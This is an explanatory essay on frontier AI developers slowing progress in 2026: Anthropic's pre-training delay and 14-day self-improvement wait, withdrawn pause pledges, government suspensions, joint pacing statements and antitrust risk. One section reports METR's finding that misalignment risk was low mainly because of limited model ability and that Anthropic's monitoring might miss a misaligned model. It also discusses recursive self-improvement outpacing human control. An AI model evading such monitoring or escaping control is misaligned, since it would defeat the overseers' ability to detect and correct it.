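Anthropic is trying a second measure that affects research speed more directly. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout this process, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

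Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that to delay the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. We would expect this gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 from a company that would accept a slower race but won't slow down much on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless.

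Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic sacrificed by delaying pre-training. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training a generation of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that passing off a planned break as a sacrifice would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, which would be a real sacrifice.

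Investors seem to have taken the news calmly. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to *AI*, a newsletter article citing Reuters (Parekh, 2026). A single day's price is weak evidence, since shares move for many reasons, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down.

Several explanations fit the delay. Amodei has worked on AI risks since before he co-founded Anthropic, so leadership probably mattered. An accident at a rival, the Hugging Face incident, mattered too. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced AI progress had to slow, both because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He urged every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

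Anthropic's competitive position may also have allowed the delay. It had the best public model at the time, and OpenAI had recently lost time to its own pauses. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is far enough ahead can be careful. The effect of size alone is less clear. Google and OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic a year earlier, and neither had announced a similar delay without an accident prompting it.

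### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026, nine months before the delay, a new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, which might have required such a delay. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do useful safety research.

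OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some companies have made a pause conditional on what competitors do. One reviewer for the institute's index called this a "moving goalpost". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that the companies' voluntary safety system has begun to erode, while governments have not yet replaced it with anything durable.

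Competition explains the change better than size does. Anthropic dropped the commitment in the same quarter that its annualised revenue more than tripled, which gave it more to lose from a disaster than ever before. Four companies with different leaders and very different amounts of money also all moved in the same direction.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post gave a numerical version of the reasoning. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI turns out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, even though Anthropic sees a 20 per cent chance of disaster if it carries on. The argument is valid, but it depends on Anthropic being right that it is safer than its rivals. Every developer could make the same calculation about itself, and if they all believe they are the safest, none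 will stop, even though they can't all be right.

Amodei still rejects a general halt. He thinks it would be infeasible, and also undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Without a stated threshold, outsiders can't know when it would stop.

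On 18 November, twelve days before Amodei announced the delay, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. The signatories may have had different complaints, since some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

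The statement doesn't contradict Anthropic's first place in the safety index, since a company can be the best of a poor group. It does raise the question of whether a relatively careful company makes the whole industry safer. Amodei believes Anthropic sets an example that other companies feel pressure to follow, and he calls this strategy the "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them. He says rivals almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this a few times.

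Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that setting an example can work but thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and that it could set the same example from second place. Nobody has measured whether the good example or the encouragement to race has the larger effect. Companies have copied one another's safety policies, but they have also weakened their pause commitments simultaneously, which suggests that they can copy retreats too.

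Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its principles. It lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal is some of the better evidence that leadership can matter, since it lost Anthropic money and brought no obvious advantage over competitors. The index's reviewers still criticised Anthropic's military work. Journalists later asked about the model's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the military had used it, so a developer can set limits for a customer without being able to see whether the customer is being careful.

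### METR's review of Anthropic

A company might also have a good safety record because its models aren't yet able to do much harm. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim had been correct in July, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

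If a company's models could not carry out a catastrophic attack even if they tried, the absence of a disaster would not be evidence that its safeguards worked. Nobody would find out whether they did until the models improved. METR thought Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic removed from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even the developer with the best grade for information sharing looked less safe to a reviewer with fuller information. But Anthropic gave METR enough access to reach that conclusion, which many companies would have been reluctant to do.

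In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could help establish whether Anthropic's delays are real, but the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic could withdraw it as it withdrew its commitment to pause.

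### Delays ordered by governments

The American government also made developers wait in 2026. Anthropic had at first restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. In June, it publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model on national security grounds. According to Nolan, it suspended both Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

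Anthropic's original restrictions on Mythos resemble Google's treatment of LaMDA, except that Anthropic was worried about harm to other people as well as to its own reputation. The suspension of Fable 5 suggests that officials and the company disagreed about how much caution was enough. It doesn't show that the officials were right, and Nolan said the government's restrictions had few rules and little transparency. But the government could stop a release without worrying about losing customers to OpenAI.

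### Attempts to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that eventually had 1,386 signatures. They warned that automated AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control, and that competition put every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development.

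The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence and John Schulman of Thinking Machines, which are smaller and much younger companies, also signed. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that nobody was willing to stop alone.

The statement's signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, who heads policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that those he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause later, with outside support. Signing therefore required little of a company, so it is weaker evidence of caution than a cancelled training run might be. It is better evidence about competition, because people with inside knowledge of the race said that it limited what their employers could do. The Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed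 shortly before, seems to have encouraged many of them to sign.

Company leaders had already made similar offers with many conditions. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported restraint only if several companies, in countries including the United States and China, all stopped at once on terms that each could verify. None of the three had defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to lift it. A developer could sincerely want such an agreement, but it could also make the offer without expecting to have to stop, if it thought China would never accept.

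In September, Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries first agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, while governments sought a wider agreement. A safety accord at the White House that month did part of this but set no limit on speed. OpenAI has since accepted that more is needed. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it called for collective action by developers, together with government measures to change their incentives and help them monitor one another. It promised detailed proposals for pacing later.

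Developers that try to agree on how fast to develop AI also risk breaking competition law, which generally forbids companies from agreeing to limit what they produce because customers usually end up with less choice or higher prices. On 18 September, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

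A few AI developers can reach a safety agreement more easily than many can, but their agreement is more likely to conflict with competition law, which exists to prevent agreements such as one among four companies that control most of a market. A promise to delay better models for safety could protect the public, or it could let the companies keep charging for their old models and spend less on new ones. Outsiders may be unable to tell which unless an independent evaluator can examine the safety reasons.

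Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. His view has some support from the autumn, when OpenAI paused on its own two days after the suit and Anthropic later delayed its pre-training, also without needing a rival's permission. Competition law matters more if developers want to jointly limit their speed, which would remove each one's fear of falling behind.

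In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about formally exempting AI developers from antitrust law. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what developers may discuss. Guidance could reduce the legal risk of sharing test results or methods for containing models. It would probably do less to protect an agreement to slow AI development, since a company that joined one would still risk a lawsuit from its customers.
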